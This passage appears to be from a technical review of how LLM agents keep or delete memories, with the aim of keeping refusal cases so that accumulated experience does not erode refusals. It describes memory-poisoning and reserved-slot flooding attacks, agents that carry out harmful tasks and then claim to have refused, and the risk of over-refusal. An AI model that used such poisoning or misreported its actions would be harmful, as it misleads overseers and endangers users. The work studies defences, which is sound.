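On average, such a sample has the same mix as the stream it came from. Suppose the office agent has 500 slots and has tried to save 10,000 entries, of which 9,900 are ordinary tasks and 100 are refusal cases. Assume for now that it correctly refused all 100. Each entry has a 5% chance of being in the store, so the store holds about 5 refusal cases.

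Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, change how reservoir sampling admits new entries and how it chooses which stored entries to overwrite. Their algorithm, class-balancing reservoir sampling, labels a class "full" once it has been the largest class in a store with no free slots. A new entry from a class that is not full always gets in and overwrites a random entry from the largest class. A new entry from a full class can replace only an entry of its own class, and does so with probability m_c/n_c, where m_c is the number of stored entries of that class and n_c is the number seen so far.

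With k classes, the algorithm guarantees that the store keeps every entry of any class that has had fewer than m/k entries. It also guarantees that the stored entries of each class are a uniform sample of that class. For the office agent, m/k is 250, so the store would hold all 100 refusal cases and 400 ordinary tasks.

*Rethinking Experience Replay* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) proposes balanced reservoir sampling, which changes only the deletion step. A new entry is still stored with probability m/n, but it overwrites an entry from the most common class. Refusal cases are then safe once stored, but new ones are less and less likely to be stored. If refusal cases make up 1% of entries, the expected number in the store after n entries is 5 × (1 + ln(n/500)), which is 20 after 10,000 entries and only 31 after 100,000.

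### Choosing the share of the rare class

Partitioning reservoir sampling lets the engineer choose a point between copying the stream and splitting the store equally. Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020), in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, set the share of class i to

pᵢ = nᵢ^ρ / Σⱼ nⱼ^ρ

where nᵢ is the number of entries of class i so far and ρ is a number the engineer picks. With counts of 9,900 and 100 and 500 slots, the formula gives:

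- ρ = 1: 100 / 10,000 = 1%, or 5 slots for refusal cases
- ρ = 0.5: 10 / (99.5 + 10) = 9.1%, or 46 slots
- ρ = 0: 1 / 2 = 50%, or 250 slots

When each entry has one label, the probability that a new entry is added to the store is its class's quota divided by the class's count. At ρ = 0.5, this is 46% for a refusal case and about 4.6% for an ordinary task. To make room, the algorithm picks a class that is over its quota and deletes the entry whose removal brings the store closest to the target.

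The table shows how many refusal cases each method would keep on average in 500 slots if they make up 1% of entries.

| Method | After 1,000 entries | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Balanced reservoir sampling | 8 | 20 | 31 |
| Partitioning, ρ = 0.5 | 10 | 46 | 46 |
| Class-balancing reservoir sampling | 10 | 100 | 250 |

With a fixed ρ, the stored share does not follow the cost rule as the stream share changes. At a 1% stream share, ρ = 0.15 gives refusal cases about 33% of the store, close to the 34% that the cost rule sets when a harmful execution is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal. If the stream share falls to 0.1%, the cost rule lowers the target to 5%, but the formula still gives 26%. An engineer who has a target share should therefore set the quota directly. *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data with Kullback-Leibler-loss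 based replay buffer updates* describes a version of reservoir sampling that steers the stored shares towards a target distribution.

### Results on imbalanced streams

Chrysakis and Moens tested their algorithm on image streams in which some classes were up to 100 times as common as others. On handwritten digits, the trained network's accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 67.9% with plain reservoir sampling. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, it was 40.2%, compared with 28.1%. The advantage shrank as the buffer grew. On pictures of clothing, it fell from 12.8 percentage points with 100 slots to 1.9 with 5,000.

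Balanced reservoir sampling has less evidence behind it. Buzzega and colleagues compared what it stored with what plain reservoir sampling stored, but on a toy stream of six equally common classes, none of them rare. Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye later tested it on photographs with a 10-to-1 imbalance in *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026). The ratio between the best- and worst-represented classes in the buffer fell from 15.4 to 1.02, and accuracy rose by 1.9 points from only about 9%. On a balanced stream, the gain was close to zero.

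These accuracy figures come from test sets with equal numbers of each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Kim and colleagues also report common and rare classes separately, which shows how much performance on common classes falls. They used photographs that could each contain several kinds of object, and scored how well the network ranked the photographs for each kind. For kinds with fewer than 200 training photographs, the score rose from 26.9% with plain reservoir sampling to 39.7% with partitioning. For kinds with more than 900, it fell only from 67.9% to 67.5%. They kept ρ between −0.2 and 0.2, and performance declined as the allocation moved further from an equal split.

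So the common classes lost very little from having fewer slots. The same may be true of an agent's ordinary tasks, since the 400th similar invoice probably adds little to the first 399. But a network revisits its whole buffer during training, whereas an agent sees only the few entries it retrieves.

### TraceRetain

The main test of retention rules on an agent's own store is TraceRetain, the system in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. It gives each entry a score and deletes the lowest-scoring ones when the store is full. The score is a weighted sum of features:

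- whether the task succeeded, and in how few steps
- the entry's age, how often the agent has retrieved it, and how recently
- how specific it is, and how much it duplicates other entries
- how similar it was to the requests that retrieved it, and how those tasks turned out

One version has fixed weights, while the other tunes them by trial and error on 20 tasks, guided by a mix of task success, speed and retrieval precision. The experiments used GPT-5-mini on simulated household tasks, with 50 slots and five retrieved entries. The table shows the number of tasks solved, including in the stress test, which had three useless failed entries for every real one.

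| Retention rule | Normal tasks (of 100, mean of two runs) | With useless entries (of 100) | New tasks, frozen store (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 86 | 88 | 39 |
| Keep everything | 97.5 | 95 | 47 |
| First-in, first-out | 96 | 94 | 48 |
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 97.5 | 96 | 48 |
| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 96 | 97 | 49 |

Memory clearly helped, but the choice of deletion rule hardly mattered. Even with random deletion, the agent solved 96 of 100 tasks in one normal run. In the test with useless entries, only the two TraceRetain versions beat no memory by a statistically significant margin, and those entries were the kind the score penalises.

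A store of 50 entries did about as well as one that kept everything, which is encouraging for quotas. If an agent can lose half its entries without solving fewer tasks, it can probably give up 46 of 500 slots to quotas. However, the agent solved 86% of these tasks with no memory, so the loss might be larger on harder tasks.

### Would these scores delete refusal memories?

If the judge recorded a correct refusal as a failure, the refusal would score lower on success, and probably on age and use as well. But a refusal takes few steps and may be unlike anything else in the store, which would raise its score.

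Suppose the score adds 1 point for success and 0.5 for frequent use, and subtracts 0.5 for near-duplicates. A routine invoice entry with all three properties scores 1. A unique, unused refusal memory scores 0 if the judge recorded a failure and 1 if it recorded a success, so correcting the judge would raise the refusal memory's score to match the invoice entry's. Tuning the weights would not help unless the tuning tasks included refusal cases. It could even do harm, because the precision measure counts a retrieved memory as relevant only if its task succeeded.

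A learned rule can have the same bias in its training labels. In *Learning What Not to Forget*, Lia and Mazumder (2026) trained a small logistic regression to decide which earlier steps of a long task an agent should keep in its prompt. Using this rule with 2,048 tokens for older steps, the agent completed 41.1% of 168 tasks, compared with 44.0% with its full history and 34.5% with only the latest steps. On the hardest tasks, it completed 14.3% with the learned rule, 31.7% with its full history and 17.5% with only the latest steps.

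The training labels mark a step as worth keeping if it introduces an identifier, such as an access token, that at least three later steps reuse. A refusal usually produces nothing to reuse, so a model trained on such labels across episodes would learn to discard refusal memories even when they had prevented harm. Lia and Mazumder exempt the five most recent steps from the limit, and an engineer could also exempt refusal memories.

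*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes *SelfSuite*, a system that comes closer to a quota. It labels each lesson "do" or "avoid", sorts lessons into buckets of at most 30, and merges near-duplicates once a bucket reaches 20. It also counts how often each lesson preceded a success or a failure, and lessons that mostly precede failures become candidates for deletion. Changing the mix of "do" and "avoid" lessons did not affect task success by more than the variation between runs. This suggests that an agent can keep cautionary lessons without completing many fewer tasks, but "avoid" lessons usually warn of mistakes in ordinary work, and Asgari and colleagues did not test refusals.

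### When a refusal depends on another entry

No retriever can find an entry that the system has deleted. *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* (Song, 2026) studies a case where this loss is easy to miss because the deleted entry looks irrelevant on its own.

Suppose the office agent has one memory of refusing to send salary data to people without payroll clearance, and another recording that a contractor lost that clearance in March. If someone asks the agent to send the contractor a salary file, it needs both entries to know it should refuse. But a rule that keeps the entries most similar to the request may delete the second, because it does not mention salaries or files.

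Song built small synthetic stores of 20 entries with chains like this one. A rule based on similarity kept the whole chain in 3% of cases with a simple word-matching encoder and 23% with a modern sentence encoder. Song's alternative raises each entry's score by the relevance of the entries that depend on it. It kept the whole chain in 90% of cases with the word-matching encoder and 100% with the sentence encoder.

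A quota for refusal memories would have the same gap, because it would protect the refusal but not the fact about clearance. The system could also protect any entry that a refusal memory relies on. But Song's benchmark supplied those links, and a real agent would have to record them when it writes the entry.

### Wrong labels and protected mistakes

A quota requires the system to label each entry when writing it, and the label may be wrong. The detector from the earlier examples flags 90% of refusal cases and 2% of ordinary tasks. Out of 10,000 entries, it would flag 90 refusal cases and 198 ordinary tasks, so only about 14 of the 46 reserved slots would hold refusal cases. If the agent had wrongly refused some of those ordinary tasks, the quota would protect examples of over-refusal.

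One remedy is to set a stricter threshold for the reserved space than for the rest of the store. A threshold that caught only 70% of refusal cases but flagged just 0.2% of ordinary tasks would fill about 36 of the 46 slots correctly. Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, found a modest benefit from a similar rule in a memory of facts about users. A stricter threshold for one category of statement cut the share of stored statements without good support from 6.2% to 4.0%, and it preserved more coverage than raising the threshold for every category. Alternatively, a person could check all 288 entries flagged over 10,000 tasks, which is a small job.

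Labeling every request correctly would not be enough, because a quota for requests the agent should refuse also reserves space for harmful executions. If the agent carried out 40 of the 100 requests it should have refused, about 18 of the 46 slots would show it complying. If the judge also approved 80% of executions but only 20% of refusals, about 33 would.

The quota should therefore reserve slots only for harmful requests that the agent refused. With separate quotas for harmful requests and refusals, harmful executions could fill the first and needless refusals the second, leaving no correct refusals in the store. The system should also use the action log to determine whether the agent refused, since Liu and colleagues found that agents sometimes act and then claim to have refused. Harmful executions can go into a separate audit file that the retriever never searches.

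### Stale and repeated entries

Protection can also keep an entry that is no longer right. If the company hires an outside accountant, the agent's old refusals to send salary data to the accountant become examples of over-refusal, but the quota stops newer ordinary entries from replacing them.

Engineers should not count on memory software to remove outdated entries. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested what happens when an organisation replaces a rule that allowed a harmful action with one that forbids it. According to its published description, the memory system mem0 deletes contradicted memories, but in the tests it kept the revoked rule with an expiry marker in one set-up and did not revoke it at all in another. A safer design would store each protected entry with the rule it relies on, so that changing the rule removes or flags the entry.

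The opposite problem is that the reserved slots fill up with one kind of case. *D-CBRS* (2022) criticises class-balancing reservoir sampling for ignoring the variety within a class. Suppose the 100 refusal memories consist of 80 data leaks, 15 payment frauds and 5 requests to delete records. A random choice of 46 would contain about 37 data leaks and only 2 deletion requests.

Separate quotas by type of harm would fix this. Class-balancing reservoir sampling within the 46 slots, with the three types as classes, would keep all 5 deletions, all 15 frauds and 26 of the data leaks. But somebody has to define the types in advance, and a new kind of harm would not fit any of them.

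*Information-Theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (Sun, Calandriello and colleagues, 2022) favours examples that the rest of the memory predicts badly instead of using class quotas, which filters out near-copies. It also tests for outliers, because the most surprising examples are often mislabelled. For an agent, this test might also reject the first example of a new kind of refusal.

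### Attacks on the reserved space

An attacker who knows about the quota could try to displace the useful entries. Suppose someone sends 1,000 versions of one blatant request and the agent refuses them all. Only about 4 of the original 100 refusals remain if the 46 slots hold a random sample of all 1,100, and none remain if the slots hold the most recent ones. Quotas by type of harm would confine the damage to one type, and a limit on entries per user would reduce it further. The developers could also write some of the protected entries themselves and make them read-only.

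A subtler attack would plant a false refusal. A forged email might convince the agent that a supplier's invoices are fraudulent, and the quota would then protect the memory of refusing to pay them. An attacker may need very few such entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on agent memory that succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. It also warns that rules based on recency or frequent use can keep hostile entries and discard legitimate ones, so dropping the quota would not remove the risk.

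Recommended safeguards include recording where each entry came from and controlling who can cause one to be written. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) proposes a filter that checks every candidate entry against a set of rules before storing it. For the reserved slots, the rule could be that an outside email alone never justifies adding a protected refusal.

### Kept but not retrieved

Even in a balanced store, an entry can go unused for a long time. Dai and colleagues simulated a balanced buffer of 200 classes, with a network revisiting eight random classes at each step. A class came up every 25 steps on average, but the longest gap was 263 steps. An agent doesn't regularly sample its store this way, so a refusal memory may sit there for years without ever being close enough to a request to be retrieved.

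A quota helps retrieval somewhat because it removes competing entries. Refusal cases are 20 times as dense as ordinary tasks around the borderline salary request, so raising their share of the store from 1% to 9% raises their share of nearby entries from 17% to 67%. The same change also affects ordinary work. For a request that resembles both classes equally, the chance that at least one of three retrieved entries is a refusal case rises from 3% to 25%, and it would be 88% if the store were split equally. Large quotas could therefore reduce the number of completed tasks even if the deleted ordinary entries were worthless.

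A smaller quota with a retrieval rule may be the better choice. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) splits the retrieved entries between good and bad outcomes, and fills any empty places with the next most similar entries. *STRATA* (2026) retrieves an experience together with an opposing one, which is presented as a warning. An office agent that retrieved a successful transfer of the salary file would then also see the time it refused such a transfer.

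Showing protected entries all the time would be simpler, but it may distract the agent. In *REM* (2026), a coding agent solved 24.9% of tasks when a retrieved record stayed in its prompt and 27.6% when the system removed the record after use. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the records described code changes, not refusals. If refusal memories have a similar effect, the system could show them while the agent decides whether to start a task and remove them once it begins. The system would need to retrieve them again before any risky step, because some dangers appear only after the agent has opened the files.

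## Changing what memories say instead of how many there are

Quotas and retrieval rules leave the execution memories unchanged. On a rival view, those memories are the main problem, because they record how to carry out a task but usually not when the agent should stop. Adding refusal memories would not fix this, since the agent would still follow incomplete instructions whenever the retriever finds no refusal.

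The office agent might send the salary file to the payroll department and then store the lesson "find the latest salary file, attach it and send it to the person who asked." The task was harmless because the payroll department asked, but the lesson leaves that out. Some systems drop such details on purpose. The prompts that Cheng and colleagues use to extract lessons forbid mentioning specific entities, so that the lessons will apply to more tasks.

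The experiments by Zhao and colleagues fit this view, since annotators traced many of the unsafe responses to advice that had been harmless in its original setting. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested the effect of content more directly, though only on ordinary tasks in simulated apps. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for the same kind of task, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 tasks with no skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The gap between the two versions must come from their content, but it is only six tasks.

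### Treating memories as references

The easiest remedy is to change how the prompt presents the memories. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without reflecting on it. They told their coding agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently, based on the current context.

| | Before memory | With memory | With memory and the instruction |
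|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

On the same 160 requests for malicious code, the instruction restored 20 of the 72 lost refusals, leaving more than 70% of the loss. Chance alone would rarely produce a gain that large (p ≈ 0.02 if the runs are independent). In the hand-written sales, service, medicine and finance cases, the instruction also lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%.

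This instruction calls for general caution but does not specify what the agent should look for. A more specific instruction did better in a different test, where agents had to turn GitHub projects containing hidden malicious code into tools. When Shao and colleagues told the agents to assess each project and refuse to package unsafe ones, the refusal rate of Qwen3-235B rose from 7.3% to 69.0%. That test did not involve memories of past tasks, so the two gains are not comparable. In addition, all 371 projects were malicious, so the result does not show how many safe ones the agents would have refused.

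Discounting memories could also make them less useful. Memory had made the coding agent better at ordinary software problems, so a fair test of the instruction would measure how much of that improvement remains.

### Trust notes and credit assignment

Each memory in TAME, the system built by Cheng and colleagues, contains the past request, the lesson, a usefulness score Q between 0 and 1, and a trust note. When the system saves the lesson, a language model called the Evaluator writes the note, which assesses the lesson's truthfulness, robustness, safety, privacy and fairness in one to three sentences. The agent later sees the note next to the lesson.

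The retriever first discards entries that are not similar enough to the new request, then picks those with the highest Q. A new lesson starts at 0.5. After each task, the Evaluator gives every retrieved memory a contribution score c from 0 to 1, and the system updates its usefulness:

Q ← Q + 0.2 · c · (r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A new lesson fully responsible for a success rises to 0.6, and one fully responsible for a failure falls to 0.4. A new lesson whose contribution was 0.1 moves to 0.51 or 0.49. This is credit assignment, in which memories that mattered more to the outcome get more of the credit or blame. Unlike the success-only rule it replaces, TAME also saves lessons from failed tasks.

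The trust notes do not affect which memories the agent retrieves. A risky lesson that helps with ordinary work therefore keeps rising in the ranking, with its note attached. Judges that mark correct refusals as failures also distort the score. If a refusal memory leads to five correct refusals and the judge counts them all as failures, its Q falls from 0.5 to 0.16, well below that of an untested lesson. This problem did not arise in the experiments, where the agents learned from ordinary tasks with accurate feedback.

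The notes may also be the wrong kind of warning. The Evaluator is prompted to judge whether a lesson is trustworthy, not when using it would be dangerous. A useful note on the salary lesson would tell the agent to send the file only to payroll staff and to ask before sending it to anyone else. But an Evaluator that has just seen a legitimate transfer could reasonably write that the lesson respects privacy, which might encourage the agent to repeat the transfer for an outsider. Ten annotators reviewed 50 cases, including the notes, and judged 91.7% of them accurate on average, but a note can describe a past task accurately and still be a poor warning about the next one.

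### Results on Trust-Memevo

The ReasoningBank trust scores given earlier come from Trust-Memevo, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues. It has 2,329 trust tests, and its ordinary tasks cover science, mathematics, tool use and coding. Each agent starts with an empty memory and takes the trust tests with its memory frozen. The trust score is the share of test items the agent handles acceptably. It includes qualities such as factual accuracy and fairness, so it is not a refusal rate.

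The evaluation compared TAME with plain ReasoningBank and two modified versions. The first prompts the system to reflect on safety when it writes a memory. The second adds an external guard when the agent generates its answer. The table shows averages of the published scores (%), with equal weight for each of the eight task sets and each of the four trust domains.

| Model and method | Task success | Trust with empty memory | Trust after the tasks |
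|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B**, no memory | 68.0 | 60.5 | – |
| ReasoningBank | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.6 |
| ReasoningBank + prompt | 77.7 | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| ReasoningBank + guard | 75.5 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| TAME | 80.5 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| **GPT-5.2**, no memory | 71.5 | 71.5 | – |
| ReasoningBank | 75.6 | 77.7 | 72.4 |
| ReasoningBank + prompt | 75.3 | 77.7 | 73.2 |
| ReasoningBank + guard | 73.1 | 75.8 | 75.6 |
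| TAME | 77.9 | 78.5 | 77.3 |

TAME had the highest average task success for both models, and its trust score fell by about one point. With plain ReasoningBank, trust fell by 3 points for Qwen3-32B and 5 for GPT-5.2. The added prompt made little difference on average, and in science GPT-5.2 had a lower trust score with it than with plain ReasoningBank (74.3% against 79.8%).

In coding with Qwen3-32B, the guard had a final trust score of 76.9%, against 52.2% for TAME. On the safety items alone, the guard scored 83.4% and TAME scored 28.7%. Compared with plain ReasoningBank, the guard lowered success on the coding tasks by only one or two points, but it lowered success on one set of science questions from 87.5% to 75.0%. For a coding agent whose main danger is writing harmful programs, these results favour the guard over the notes.

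Factors other than its notes may explain TAME's lead. With Qwen3-32B, TAME already had a higher trust score than ReasoningBank when both memories were empty. With GPT-5.2, almost all of its advantage in task success came from 150 competition mathematics problems, of which TAME solved 73.3% and ReasoningBank 58.7%. Without those problems, TAME averages 78.5% and ReasoningBank 78.0%.

An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, found only small effects. Cheng and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.2 on the science tasks:

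| Version | Trust after first task set | Trust after second task set |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAME | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| Without trust notes | 80.2% | 80.7% |
| Without notes or credit assignment | 79.3% | 80.2% |

A difference of 0.7 points is about seven of the 946 science trust items. Removing both parts lowered task success by 1.0 point on the first set and 1.3 on the second. The rest of TAME's design may therefore matter more than the notes. Its prompt, for example, describes the memories as hints and tells the agent to focus on the current problem, which is similar to the instruction to treat memories as references. But science was a poor choice for this test because trust fell by only 1.5 points there even with plain ReasoningBank. An ablation in coding or tool use would be more informative.

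Tool use is the domain closest to the office agent's work, and TAME's results there were weaker. With GPT-5.2, it completed 44.0% of the tasks, compared with 44.8% for ReasoningBank and 48.6% without memory. With Qwen3-32B, it completed 60.6%, compared with 62.4% for ReasoningBank. TAME did prevent most of GPT-5.2's loss of trust, ending at 72.8% against ReasoningBank's 58.1%. Most of that gap came from privacy, where the scores were 87.8% and 49.0%. On safety, TAME ended slightly lower than ReasoningBank, at 70.0% against 71.0%. The notes might help an office agent protect salary data without making it more likely to refuse harmful requests in general.

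### Testing a lesson before saving it

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, attach a condition to each lesson and test it before the agent can keep it. They found that without such a test, lessons often helped with similar tasks but did harm when the agent applied them to tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did the most harm, and narrowing their scope repaired many of them. This supports the view that missing conditions are a large part of the problem.

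Their method, falsification-gated self-evolution, turns each lesson into a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what to do, what should happen, and how to check the result. The salary lesson might become "if the person asking works in payroll, send the file". The agent then tries the lesson temporarily on 8 similar tasks, 16 tasks chosen to make it fail, and 16 tasks that it can already do. Some of the tasks chosen to make it fail are decoys, which resemble the original but require different behaviour. The system saves the lesson if:

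- the average score on similar tasks rises by at least 3 percentage points
- the lesson fails on no more than 5% of the tasks chosen to make it fail
- the average loss on tasks the agent can already do is at most 1 point

One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so at these settings a lesson has to pass all 16. If a useful lesson fails, the system can narrow the lesson's condition once and test it again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

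Passing 16 tests is limited evidence that a lesson is reliable. A lesson that fails 17% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 16. It takes 59 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate that allows for this uncertainty, but their default gate uses the raw failure rate.

Removing the tasks chosen to make lessons fail raised the share of saved lessons that were harmful from 3.6% to 10.6% and lowered success on WebArena from 39.8% to 37.4%. In one run, the gate saved 104 of 380 candidate lessons and rejected 101 others that had helped enough on similar tasks. Stricter admission thus increased the number of completed tasks, but it takes many test runs. Each completed task can produce up to three candidate lessons, and each lesson is tested on 40 cases, with and without the lesson, so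 one task can require 240 extra runs.

For the office agent, a good decoy would be an outside accountant who asks for the salary file. A lesson without a condition would fail that test, as long as the checker rewards refusing or asking. In many of these benchmarks, a program can check whether the agent completed the task, but usually a person or a language model has to judge whether it should have refused. When Tang and colleagues used a language model as the judge for the gate, WebArena success fell to 36.7%.

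The class mix also matters for the tests. If an engineer drew 16 test cases at random from a history with 1% refusal cases, the chance of including at least one would be only 15%. The method picks cases by similarity and can generate new ones, which should help. But its archive of tasks the agent can already do would leave out any refusals that the judge had marked as failures. An engineer could reserve places for refusal cases among the tests, just as a quota reserves places in the store.

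### Keeping records and discarding lessons

A bad lesson can return after the system deletes it. If the lesson led the agent to make a mistake, the agent may later draw the same lesson from the record of that task. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Their system, Anti-Persistence, keeps only the records of past tasks and their outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves a few records and either shows them to the agent directly or uses them to write guidance, which it discards afterwards. The guidance can be a set of action patterns, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. The system chooses among these options based on how well each worked on similar tasks.

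This could help with refusals because the original record still shows who received the salary file. Unlike a lesson written months earlier, guidance written for the accountant's request could take that difference into account.

On ordinary tasks, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9% success across three models and three benchmarks (household chores, shopping and elementary science), compared with 53.5% for a memory of records alone and 49.0% for a memory of lessons alone. A more controlled comparison changed only whether the system discarded its guidance or saved it for later. Discarding it was better in all four cases. On household chores, the advantage was 28 points for Llama-4-Scout but only 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

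These experiments measured task success and the number of model calls. The design could go wrong with refusals because it still depends on the recorded outcomes. It writes action patterns and plans only from successful tasks, and lists of mistakes mainly from failures. If the judge marked a correct refusal as a failure, the agent might write itself a rule against refusing, and if the judge marked a harmful execution as a success, the agent could use that execution as an example to follow. Keeping the original records preserves the judge's errors along with the facts of each case.

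### Linking opposed experiences

*STRATA* deals with memories that look alike but call for opposite actions. An agent cooling a substance may retrieve instructions for heating one, because both tasks involve the same materials and tools. The system links such entries in advance, so that retrieving one also retrieves the other as a warning.

The table shows average scores on three benchmarks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

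| Benchmark | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (elementary science) | 78.7 | 96.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 89.5 | 98.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | 43.8 | 45.6 |

The gain was small on WebArena, which has few opposed actions. The ScienceWorld result comes from only 23 tasks, each run three times. In three tasks designed as traps, the warning always appeared in the prompt, but success still depended on whether the model followed it.

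These scores measure task success, and the links would have to change before they could help with refusals. The links come from a fixed list of opposites, such as heat and cool or create and delete. The payroll department's request and the accountant's request both involve sending the salary file, so the list would not connect them. An engineer could add a rule that links two entries when they involve the same action and object but the agent completed one task and correctly refused the other. In the earlier retrieval example, the refusal memory with a similarity of 0.60 would then reach the prompt along with the execution memories that outscored it. This would work even if refusals were one entry in 100,000, as long as the store still held the relevant refusal.

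*STRATA* also attaches warnings from failed tasks to execution memories. A published entry about deleting read emails has seven warnings, all about doing the job correctly, such as checking every mailbox or getting the date right. None is about asking before deleting anything. This is only one entry, but it shows what an agent is likely to learn from failures in ordinary work. To get warnings about when to stop, the system needs refusal cases to learn from or people to write the warnings.

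### Warnings and refusal memories together

Only one of these five methods has a measured effect on refusals.

| Method | Main outcomes measured |
|---|---|
| Instruction to treat memories as references | Refusals, attack success, unsafe answers |
| TAME | Task success, broad trust score |
| Falsification-gated self-evolution | Task success, harm from saved lessons |
| Anti-Persistence | Task success, number of model calls |
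| STRATA | Task success, time and computing cost |

A warning attached to an execution memory has an advantage over a separate refusal memory because it reaches the prompt whenever the execution memory does. When refusals are rare, most prompts may contain no refusal memory, but a warning on every execution memory would appear in nearly all of them. The warning also takes up no extra retrieval slot, so it would work with ReasoningBank's default of a single retrieved experience.

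The earlier log-odds model gives a rough idea of how the two approaches might combine. In that model, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 51% with three execution memories, and 37% if a refusal memory twice as strong replaced one of them. If a warning instead halved the effect of each execution memory, the rate would be 44%. Doing both would lower it to 33%. These effect sizes are assumptions, but the methods could complement each other because a warning that only cancels the effect of execution memories can at best return the agent to its behaviour without memory. Lowering the attack success rate further requires something that encourages refusal, such as a refusal memory or a stronger warning.

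Stronger warnings could also cause over-refusal. If every memory carried a warning, the agent would see warnings with ordinary requests about as often as with harmful ones. It might then ask for confirmation before every invoice, or learn nothing from the warning because it is always there. A narrow condition such as "only for payroll staff" should cause less over-refusal than a general call for caution, because most ordinary requests would meet it.

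Four versions of the same store would be enough to compare the approaches. They would cover every combination of including or omitting warnings and refusal memories, with the same number of entries retrieved in each.
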